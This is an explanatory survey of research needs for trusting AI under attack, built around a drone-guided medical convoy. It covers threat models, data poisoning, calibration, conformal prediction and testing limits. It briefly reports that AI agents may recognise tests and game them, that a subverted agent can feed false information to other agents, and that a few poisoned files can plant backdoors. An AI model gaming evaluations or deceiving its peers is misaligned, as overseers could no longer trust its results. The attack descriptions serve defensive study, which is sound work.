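# Trusting AI in contested environments: research needs in uncertainty quantification, adversarial robustness, constrained optimization and verification

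## What a contested environment demands of an AI system

In a contested environment, an opponent tries to deny, deceive or degrade a system. The opponent may jam the system's radio, tamper with its sensor inputs, corrupt its models' training data, or watch it long enough to predict what it will do. Mistakes by an AI system that reads images or plans routes in such a setting can get people killed, so the people who field it need evidence beforehand that it will keep working under attack. Much of that evidence comes from research in uncertainty quantification, adversarial robustness, constrained optimization and verification.

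An environment is contested when an opponent looks for the weakest point in a system, not merely when conditions are hard. Fog, floods and unfamiliar terrain also cause errors, often through distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. A significant amount of work on robust AI has addressed this kind of natural degradation, according to the description of DARPA's *SABER*, a US defence research programme on securing battlefield AI.

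### The convoy example

For example, a convoy might have to carry medical supplies from a depot to a clinic through a network of 20 road segments. A drone photographs every segment. A classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, labels each segment clear or blocked. A planner uses the labels to pick a route within limits on time, fuel and risk, and a controller steers the convoy along the route, sets its speed and stops it when necessary. An opponent who wants the convoy to arrive late or not at all can interfere with any of these parts.

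The convoy's task resembles real ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Route Optimization in Post-Disaster Road Assessment* (2025) describes how drones identified blocked roads after Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, which helped relief teams decide what to clear first. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) replaces the convoy's two labels with finer categories, developed in consultation with US federal and local agencies. These separate partial from total flooding and obstruction, and include crumbling surfaces and roads partly under mud. Using only two labels matters because a truck may get through a partly flooded road that stops an ambulance, and somebody has to decide in advance which label that road gets. The same paper notes that road-damage models lack operational validation, so even the peaceful version of the task is at an early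 stage.

### What the opponent changes

Suppose the classifier gets 19 of the 20 segments right and the convoy follows a fixed route of 6 segments. If the single error falls at random, the probability that it is on the route is 6/20, or 30 percent. An opponent who knows the roads will put the error on the one bridge that the convoy has to cross, which raises that probability to 100 percent while the classifier's accuracy stays at 95 percent. Average accuracy over many images is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an opponent selects the image.

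Communications and computing power may also disappear. *Drones4Good* (2023) describes a disaster-relief drone whose images become available only after landing if it flies beyond radio range. The crew knows that range and can plan the flight around it, but a jammer can cut the link just as the drone reaches the segment that matters. The convoy then has only the computer it carries, with no access to a large model on a distant server or to an analyst who could check a doubtful image.

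The third difference is that feedback is slower and less complete. A model's operators can correct it only if they find out when it was wrong. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of machine learning in physical systems, gives the example of a self-driving car, which can observe where a pedestrian went a few seconds after predicting it. The convoy finds out hours later whether the classifier was right, and only about the roads it drives. If the classifier wrongly labels a segment blocked, the planner avoids it and nobody discovers the mistake. The record therefore leaves out this kind of error, and the opponent can skew it further by leaving a road open for a week and blocking it on the eighth day.

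### Where the four fields enter

Uncertainty quantification gives each output a measure of how far to trust it, such as a 90 percent probability that segment 7 is clear. The planner, which acts on the classifier's output, can use this measure to avoid doubtful segments or send the drone back for another look. The measure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right. About 90 percent of the segments given a 90 percent probability of being clear should turn out to be clear.

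Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep performing under deliberate attack. Any claim about it needs a threat model, which states what the opponent knows, wants and can change. In the example, adversarial robustness mainly concerns the classifier. The opponent can alter the scene in front of the camera during the mission. Long before the mission, the opponent can also try poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from to change its later behaviour.

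The planner uses constrained optimization to find the best plan within stated limits, for example the lowest-risk route that takes no more than six hours and 200 litres of fuel. An opponent makes this harder because the plan must stay within those limits under the road conditions the opponent might cause, as well as under expected conditions.

Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. A specification for the classifier might require its label to stay the same whenever no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, and one for the controller might require the convoy always to stop short of a segment marked blocked. A proof that the controller meets its specification would hold even if the classifier had marked the wrong segment, so verification eventually has to cover the whole chain.

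### The AI Forge challenges

In June 2026 three US government bodies published a list of what they think research still has to deliver. DARPA's *AI Forge* is the joint work of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It draws on a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The list has 15 challenges in three groups, or thrusts, and the partners intend to revise it every six months. The thrust on adversarial robustness has five:

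1. Compromised training data. The partners think that nobody can realistically guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data, and warn that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. They ask for ways to bound the influence of suspect data, and for tests that expose a backdoor even when the files themselves stay hidden.
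2. Adversaries that adapt. An attacking AI system can send thousands of probes a second and learn from the replies. The partners want richer threat models that cover whole campaigns, and defences that notice probing while the system runs and raise its cost.
3. Groups of AI agents. One subverted member can feed false information to the rest, as a captured second drone might do to the convoy. The need here is for protocols that work with untrustworthy participants, isolate them, and let the others continue the mission in reduced form.
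4. Continual learning. A system that learns from incoming data can keep up with a changing situation, but the data stream then becomes a way in for the opponent. Research has to find out how to tell harmless distribution shift from planted data, and how to remove bad inputs without retraining everything.
5. Credible measurement. Certification officials need common metrics, realistic threat models and repeatable tests, so that a result from a team of hired attackers can support a decision to deploy.

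The fourth challenge assumes that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks. DARPA and its partners hold this view but do not argue for it at length, and it deserves some doubt. The benefits are smaller for the convoy than for a system with quick and complete feedback, because the convoy's labels arrive late and mostly come from roads it had already classified as clear.

DARPA says industry has not solved these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff, so private companies focus elsewhere and the work remains underfunded. Strout (2019), in *The 3 major security threats to AI*, reported an estimate by Jason Matheny, then head of a Washington research centre on security and technology, that less than one percent of AI development money went towards addressing security weaknesses. That is one expert's figure from seven years ago, and the agencies behind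 AI Forge have an interest in describing a gap for public funds to fill. DARPA's explanation also fits some challenges better than others. Few commercial customers would pay for a road classifier that survives jamming, but a company that sells AI agents has its own reasons to keep strangers from hijacking them.

Under the thrust on AI control, which is about making systems carry out human intent, DARPA and its partners also call for models that recognise the limits of their own competence and stop to ask a human for guidance when the stakes are high. The convoy's classifier, for example, would report that it cannot judge a photograph instead of guessing. But this requires contact with a human, which a jammed radio prevents. Somebody therefore has to decide before departure what the convoy does if it asks for guidance and gets no reply.

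AI Forge is so far a statement of needs. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the website of the forum that will manage the research, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Projects are to last 12 months, and the first round caps each project's budget at $1.5 million.

### The National Academies' research gaps

The second agenda is older and broader. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, released this study in October 2025, and it describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It covers safety engineering in general, including automated vehicles, medical robots, power grids and other machines whose failure can injure people or damage property. The committee lists vulnerability to attack as one of several weaknesses of machine learning, but it does tell engineers to include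 attacks in their scenarios and tests.

The National Academies committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of the best image classifier it cites, measured on a standard benchmark, with a common requirement in safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, and the committee does not expect better learning alone to close the gap. It suggests, among other measures, adding sensors that work when the camera fails. If a camera and a radar each fail 3 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together in only 9 cases out of 10,000. But an opponent who jams the radar while altering what the camera sees makes the failures coincide, which removes most of the gain.

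Of the study's ten numbered gaps, the first two concern the need for better data specifications and benchmarks, and the fourth and fifth concern the need for ways to detect accidental correlations and explain predictions. The other six directly affect whether the convoy's owner can trust it.

Gap 3 concerns learning. Standard methods assume a single, unchanging distribution of inputs. The National Academies want methods that divide the task into scenarios and keep risk below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. Suppose a classifier errs on 1 percent of images in dry daylight and 10 percent during floods, and floods account for 5 percent of missions. Its average error rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 percent, but an opponent who waits for a flood faces a classifier that errs 10 percent of the time. A method that keeps risk below the limit for every mix of scenarios would handle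 that choice of timing, but not an opponent who alters the flood images to push the error rate above 10 percent. The committee also warns that a single model built for every case may be extremely conservative, and suggests combining robustness with real-time adaptation. Such adaptation raises the problem of poisoned data streams described in AI Forge's fourth challenge.

Gap 6 is the lack of a general way to represent uncertainty about complex predictions. A planner needs the probability that a whole route is open, which depends on how blockages are related as well as on the separate probabilities for each segment. For example, a route might have six segments, each with a 5 percent chance of being blocked. If blockages are independent, the route is open with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. If one flood blocks either all six segments or none, the probability is 95 percent. If an opponent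 has the material for exactly one roadblock, at most one segment can be blocked, so the six chances add up to 30 percent and the route is open with probability 70 percent.

Gap 7 is the corresponding problem for calibration, where engineers have good methods for simple outputs but improvise for complicated ones. According to the National Academies, calibration still depends on an assumed distribution of cases after deployment, and no choice of method removes this limitation. The opponent tries to make that assumption false. Engineers can update the calibration during use if true labels keep coming in, but the convoy gets few labels and so has little evidence of when the assumption has failed.

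Verification (gap 8) requires specifying what is to be proved, which is already difficult. The National Academies ask how one would specify that an image contains a car, and "blocked road" is no easier. Methods exist for proving that small pixel changes don't change an image's label, but the committee found that, at the end of 2024, they worked only on models orders of magnitude smaller than the leading perception models. It also considers such proofs more relevant to malicious attacks than to most safety problems, where changes in weather matter more and are hard to express as simple changes to pixels. The convoy needs protection against both attacks and changes in weather. Some attacks, such as a tarpaulin painted to look like rubble, also change the image too much for these proofs to cover.

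Gaps 9 and 10 are about evaluation. The National Academies distinguish reliability under expected conditions, robustness under somewhat abnormal ones, and resilience, the ability to perform or recover when something unforeseen happens. Machine-learning researchers have mostly measured the reliability of single models and have largely not addressed resilience. The committee wants tests of the whole system in its intended use, with task-specific measures, because general performance scores are usually not enough to judge safety. DARPA's *AIQ* programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees of what AI can and cannot do, responds to a similar concern. For the convoy, the relevant measure is the share of missions that arrive within their limits while under attack, though any such figure becomes outdated as the opponent learns from each mission.

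Neither agenda has a separate numbered entry for planning under constraints. The National Academies come closest to covering it when they recommend that a vehicle slow down and move closer to see an object it cannot identify. This is sound on an ordinary road, but on a contested one, anyone who can make the camera's identifications uncertain can also make the convoy slow down at a place they choose.

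## Defining the opponent, the operating conditions and the tolerable failure rate

The requirement "the classifier must withstand attack" is too vague to test, because no result would clearly violate it. To make it testable, the convoy's owner has to write down a threat model, the conditions in which the classifier must work, and a tolerable failure rate derived from the harm a failure would cause.

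### The threat model

A threat model for the convoy must cover the opponent's knowledge, access, budget and goal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, provides terms for most of these in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and distinguishes three goals. An availability attack stops the system from doing its job in time, for example with images that take the convoy's computer unusually long to process. An integrity attack makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, as a disguised roadblock would. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. An opponent who learns enough about the convoy's classifier can build a copy and practise attacks on it.

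An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through gray-box to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing of its inner workings. NIST lists six capabilities that describe an attacker's access. Five concern control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs the model receives in use. The sixth is the ability to query the model and see its replies.

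NIST does not classify attacks by budget, so the owner has to add it as a number. The complete threat model might read as follows: the opponent has captured a drone and can run its classifier, can try 3,000 disguised roadblocks on it before the mission, can place objects on any segment but cannot touch the convoy's own software or training data, and wants the convoy to drive onto a blocked segment. Any of these assumptions may go out of date. NIST also warns that most defences rest on what has worked in practice rather than on security proofs, and that newly discovered attacks may defeat them. The owner should therefore date the threat model and revise it.

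### Operating conditions and tolerable harm

The National Academies describe racing drones that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat them easily. The drones' win was evidence about only one track, and a requirement has to name the conditions its evidence covers. For the convoy's classifier, these include flying height, light, season, weather and the kinds of blockage. NASA, in its software handbook, expects developers to record operating conditions, hazards and remaining risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The convoy also needs a rule for what to do outside the listed conditions, where the owner has no evidence.

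The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm the owner would accept. A failure means labelling a blocked segment "clear". The opposite error causes a detour and needs its own, looser limit. Suppose the owner would accept casualties from an unexpected roadblock on one mission in 250, and that one in five such encounters causes casualties. Then at most one mission in 50 may send the convoy onto a blocked segment. The planner picks the route after seeing the labels, so a wrong "clear" on any of the 20 segments can send the convoy onto it. If the classifier mislabels each blocked segment with probability *p*, the chance of at least one such error per mission is at most 20*p*. Setting 20*p* equal to 1/50 gives *p* = 1/1,000. The starting figure of one in 250 is a judgement that depends on what the clinic's patients lose if the convoy stays at home.

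### How many trials a failure rate takes

Suppose a tester shows the classifier *n* blocked segments, chosen independently, and it gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester chooses *n* to make that probability 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*p*. The last column of the table shows how many missions would supply the trials if each one encountered two blocked segments.

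| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,498 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 149,786 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 1.5 billion |

The 95 percent confidence describes the test, not the probability that the classifier is good enough. A classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The test can also reject good classifiers. One with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials to give the same confidence.

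The trials must also resemble the missions. Three thousand photographs of the same 30 roadblocks are much weaker evidence than photographs of 3,000 different ones. If floods make up 5 percent of the trials, only about 150 of the 3,000 show a flood, and getting all 150 right rules out only flood failure rates above about 2 percent. An owner who needs a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 during floods needs 3,000 flood trials.

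Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software whose failure can bring down an aircraft. They assumed a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years.

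Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modeling, extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment the rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. On that trend the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run several separately written versions and combine their outputs by voting. This works only if the versions fail independently, which testing cannot establish at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a camera and a radar that are supposed to fail independently.

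Other specialists have reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that *IEC 61508*, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding systems, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

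How far this limits the convoy depends on the component. In Butler and Finelli's formula, test time grows with the number of inputs a system handles per hour. A controller that issues ten commands a second is as hard to test as an aircraft's flight controls. The classifier handles only 20 photographs per mission, and at a tenth of a second each, a computer can process 300,000 in a little over eight hours. The main limit on testing the classifier is the supply of varied photographs of blocked roads with checked labels. Collecting 3,000 is feasible, 300,000 would take a very large effort, and 3 billion is not feasible.

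### An opponent who rehearses

The calculation treats each trial as a random draw from the conditions the convoy will meet. An opponent with a captured drone can search for a disguise that fools its classifier, and the same formula gives the chance of success. If one disguise in 1,000 works, the chance of finding at least one in 2,995 random tries is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or 95 percent. At a tenth of a second per image, the search takes five minutes. The opponent then builds a roadblock with that disguise on the bridge the convoy has to cross. As long as the classifier makes the same mistake each time, its failure rate there is 100 percent, even though the owner's test of 2,995 trials without a failure is still valid for random roadblocks.

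This is why the threat model needs a budget. To hold the opponent's chance of success to 5 percent over *B* random tries, *p* must be small enough that (1 − *p*)ᴮ is at least 0.95. Putting that value of *p* into the trial formula gives

*n* = *B* × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58*B*

The tester therefore needs 58 failure-free trials for every try the opponent can make. Against the 3,000 tries in the convoy's threat model, the classifier needs a failure rate below about one in 58,000, so the requirement of one in 1,000 was far too lenient. Demonstrating the lower rate takes about 175,000 trials. If the opponent leaves the computer running for an hour, *B* rises to 36,000 and the tester needs 2.1 million checked photographs.

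Real attacks can be harder or easier than this. A disguise that works on a stored image may fail when the drone flies at another height or in different light, so the opponent has to find one that survives such changes. But an opponent who can run the classifier can alter a disguise step by step, keeping the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake, which may take far fewer than 3,000 tries. Random trials cannot measure resistance to that kind of search. Testers also need to run their own attacks and measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under every attack the threat model allows.

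### Failures that repeat

An opponent gains most from failures that recur. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently 18 general-purpose AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants in a group four times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

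Roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and an opponent who finds such a failure once can reuse it. The other half came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. For those, taking several photographs and comparing the answers might help the convoy.

When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four variants, so a tester who tries a single version of a scene can easily miss the one that fails. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models did so. An opponent without a captured drone might therefore test disguises on another model and still find one that works against the drone.

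Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their percentages don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions or on photographs of roads. The weakness they found is still relevant to the convoy, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause.

### Predicting performance in use

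Even without an opponent, a test score is only a proxy for performance in use. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for treating a high score as a sign of wider ability: the model must not have trained on the test data, and it must have learned the concepts the test covers. A classifier that recognises roadblocks by the orange cones beside them fails the second condition, even if it never trained on the test data. In its AI Forge report, DARPA adds that capable AI agents may learn that they are being tested and game the test.

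The call for proposals for the AIQ programme, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets out the hypothesis that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modelling, can provide the guarantees it seeks. The programme concerns generative AI, which produces text or images, and sets three levels of guarantee:

1. Specific problems. From a model's results on some problems, a theory should predict its results on others close by. For the convoy, this might mean predicting from photographs taken at 100 metres whether a model will recognise a fallen tree from 120.
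2. Classes of problems. The theory should cover a whole ability, and combinations of abilities. An example would be whether a model that can recognise water and estimate depth can also tell when a ford is impassable.
3. Natural classes. Here the question runs the other way: given a class of problems, which model design will handle it best? An answer could guide the choice of a design before anyone trains it.

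At the first level, predictions should come within 5 percent of the measured test value. DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each, starting in January 2025. Some teams develop theories and others test them. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to build MAGNET, a toolkit for testing the theories. Researchers enter a theoretical claim and its assumptions on an "evaluation card", and MAGNET runs experiments that could confirm or refute the claim. The toolkit was still a prototype when *MAGNET*, a paper for a December 2025 workshop, described the plan for it.

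On 10 July 2026 the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, gave a keynote at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in Seoul. His abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, states that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that the keynote covered Kitware's work and the use of AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Such a check shows whether a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for a particular model, which MAGNET is meant to test. Neither the abstract nor Kitware's account reports a guarantee for a system in use.

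*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026), funded through AIQ, presents a method for predicting a model's score on a test from very few of its answers, or from its answers to other tests. The method compares the answers that different models gave to similar questions and infers a missing score from the scores of models that answered alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best version was off by 0.05 on average in the most favourable setting, with eight answers per test. Because this is an average, many individual predictions miss by more. With no answers from the test in question and little other data, the average error rose to 0.17 on one of the two collections of tests.

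Helm and colleagues predict test scores from other test results, and AIQ's 5 percent target also applies to held-out test items. The convoy's owner needs a theory that uses the classifier's test record, the operating conditions and the threat model to put an upper limit on the share of missions that will fail. The trial formula gives such a limit only if the missions have the same random mix of roadblocks as the tests, which can't be assumed when the opponent chooses the roadblocks.

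## Estimating how uncertain a model's output is

A failure rate summarises the classifier's record over many photographs, but the planner needs to know which labels are doubtful among the 20 photographs from today's flight. Several methods can estimate how doubtful each label is, if mission conditions match those during calibration. Even then, the best available guarantee holds only on average, so the classifier can meet it and still miss a large share of the blocked roads.

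### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of roulette, where you can't predict a single spin but you know how often each number comes up in the long run. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more information can reduce it. For example, labelled photographs of gravel roads will help a classifier that wasn't trained on any, but further training won't bring back the detail lost when rain blurs a photograph.

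The standard way to separate the two is to train several models on the same data and compare their answers. Entropy measures doubt in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even chance between two labels:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The first term on the right measures noise and the second measures ignorance. Suppose ten classifiers give a segment an average 50 percent probability of being blocked, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. If all ten give 50 percent, the full bit is noise. If five give 95 percent and five give 5 percent, each prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits are ignorance.

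In experiments, the two measures often fail to track the sources of uncertainty they are meant to capture. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025), noise measures are about as good as ignorance measures at spotting inputs unlike the training data, which ignorance measures are supposed to detect. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites three studies in which the noise measures did better. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. When a model has a systematic bias, the usual methods count some of the resulting error as noise, so they overstate noise and understate ignorance.

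Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition of ignorance, as the part of uncertainty that more data removes, contradicts the usual measure of it. In a version of the proof's example adapted to the convoy, every training photograph shows a paved road, and a dark patch on the local gravel is equally likely to be floodwater or harmless wet stone. The measure counts this doubt as one bit of ignorance, because anyone who knew the local gravel would have no doubt. A single labelled photograph of the gravel would settle it, but a million more photographs of paved roads would leave it at one bit, so it does not meet the definition.

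Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can reduce from ignorance that requires data from elsewhere. This distinction is more useful to the convoy's owner, who has to decide where to send the drone for training photographs. The planner can base its decisions on total uncertainty and treat the split between noise and ignorance as a rough diagnosis.

### Adjusting the probabilities

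Three scores describe how good a model's probabilities are. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

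A low ECE does not show that a model's confidence scores distinguish its correct outputs from its errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy. For example, a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time and reports 95 percent confidence for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the planner decide which segment to photograph again.

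Temperature scaling is the cheapest correction. A neural network produces a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels, if the leading score is ahead by *d*, the leading label's probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

where the temperature *T* is normally 1. A lead of 4 gives 98 percent at *T* = 1 and 88 percent at *T* = 2. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled photographs, and because they fit only one number, the National Academies note, they need very little data. The correction applies the same *T* to every photograph, so it can't repair a classifier that is overconfident in rain and underconfident in sunshine. With two labels it also leaves the ranking of photographs by confidence unchanged.

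An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that start training from different random values. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. At a tenth of a second per photograph and network, they need ten seconds for the convoy's 20 segments, which is acceptable. Averaging usually improves both accuracy and calibration, but it does not correct mistakes that all five networks share. Young also proved that disagreement between the networks can shrink to zero while real ignorance remains, because training moves them all towards the same answer. In one experiment, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true level of ignorance stayed flat.

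Bayesian methods consider every possible setting of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They average the predictions from all these settings, giving more influence to those that were more plausible beforehand and that explain the data better. No computer can do this exactly for millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network perhaps 30 times with random parts switched off. Both mostly consider settings close to a single solution and can miss very different networks that fit the data equally well. Even the exact calculation would depend on how plausible each setting was judged to be beforehand, and on the assumption that some setting of the weights describes the world correctly.

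### Split conformal prediction

None of these corrections comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing the single label with a prediction set, which contains the true label with a chosen probability. The split version, so called because it keeps calibration data apart from training data, works as follows for 999 photographs and an error level of 5 percent:

1. Collect 999 labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on.
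2. Give each photograph a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. A confident mistake scores close to 1.
3. Sort the scores and find the threshold. Its rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of photographs and *α* the error level. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
4. For a new photograph, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one, and put every label at or below the threshold into the set.

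If the 950th score is 0.82, every label with a probability of at least 18 percent enters the set. A photograph with 90 percent for "clear" and 10 percent for "blocked" gets the set {clear}. One with 70 percent for "clear" and 30 percent for "blocked" gets {clear, blocked}, which marks the segment as doubtful.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration photographs and the new one would not change their joint probability. If this holds, the new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95 percent chance of falling in the first 950, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee does not depend on how the classifier works. A poor classifier has the same coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, but more of its sets contain both labels.

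The 95 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. For any one set of 999 photographs, the true coverage is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of 95.

### What an average guarantee can hide

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) stresses that guarantees of this type do not apply to any particular input, class or subgroup. Suppose 2 percent of photographs show blocked roads and the prediction sets miss 40 percent of those. In 10,000 photographs there are 200 blocked roads, and 80 of them get the set {clear}. These misses add 0.8 percentage points to the total error, so the sets can still meet the 5 percent limit if they are wrong for no more than 420 clear roads. But this classifier misses 400 of every 1,000 blocked segments, and the convoy required it to miss no more than one.

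The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. About 20 of 999 random photographs show blocked roads. With 20 scores and a 5 percent error level, the rank is 21 × 0.95, rounded up to 20, so the threshold is the largest score. An error level of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 photographs of blocked roads, so an owner who collects photographs at random needs about 50,000.

Even that guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 blocked roads, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that the true miss rate is above one in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 2,995 photographs, as many as the failure-free test needs for the same rate. Unlike the test, conformal prediction achieves the rate with any classifier, because it adds "blocked" to doubtful sets. But if the classifier is poor, nearly every clear road also gets both labels,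 which gives the planner almost no information.

### Why no method can cover every photograph

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each individual photograph. *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression* (Lei and Wasserman, 2014) proved that no useful method can offer this without further assumptions about the data.

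The reason is that the drone never takes exactly the same photograph twice. The calibration data fit a world in which this photograph shows a clear road as well as they fit an otherwise identical world in which this photograph and a few almost identical ones show a blocked road. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold in both worlds. The set must therefore contain "clear" and "blocked" each at least 95 percent of the time, so it must contain both together at least 90 percent of the time. When the prediction is a number, such as the depth of water on a road, the interval has infinite expected length.

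In *The Limits of Distribution-free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) examined the weaker goal of 95 percent coverage for every possible group that makes up at least, say, 2 percent of photographs. A crude method achieves this by using sets that miss no more than 0.1 percent of all photographs. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 0.1 percent divided by 2 percent, or 5 percent. Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. With 999 calibration photographs, an error level of 0.1 percent makes the largest score the threshold, so a single confident mistake by the model on a calibration photograph can put both labels into almost every set.

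These results rule out guarantees for groups that nobody has specified. The owner can still get a guarantee for a short list of groups chosen in advance, such as blocked roads in floods and blocked roads at night, if there are enough photographs of each.

### Confidence and abstention in language models

The convoy's owner might use a general-purpose AI model to read the photographs or extract road closures from written reports. Such a model can state its confidence in words or numbers, and it can abstain (decline to answer). Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that stated confidence carries some information but is often far too high.

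ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing among the four options and stating 25 percent would give a Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. All of these models have since had successors.

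Predictions about harder work were much less accurate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7 percent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 percent every time. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714: it solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems chosen for their high estimates will include many overestimates.

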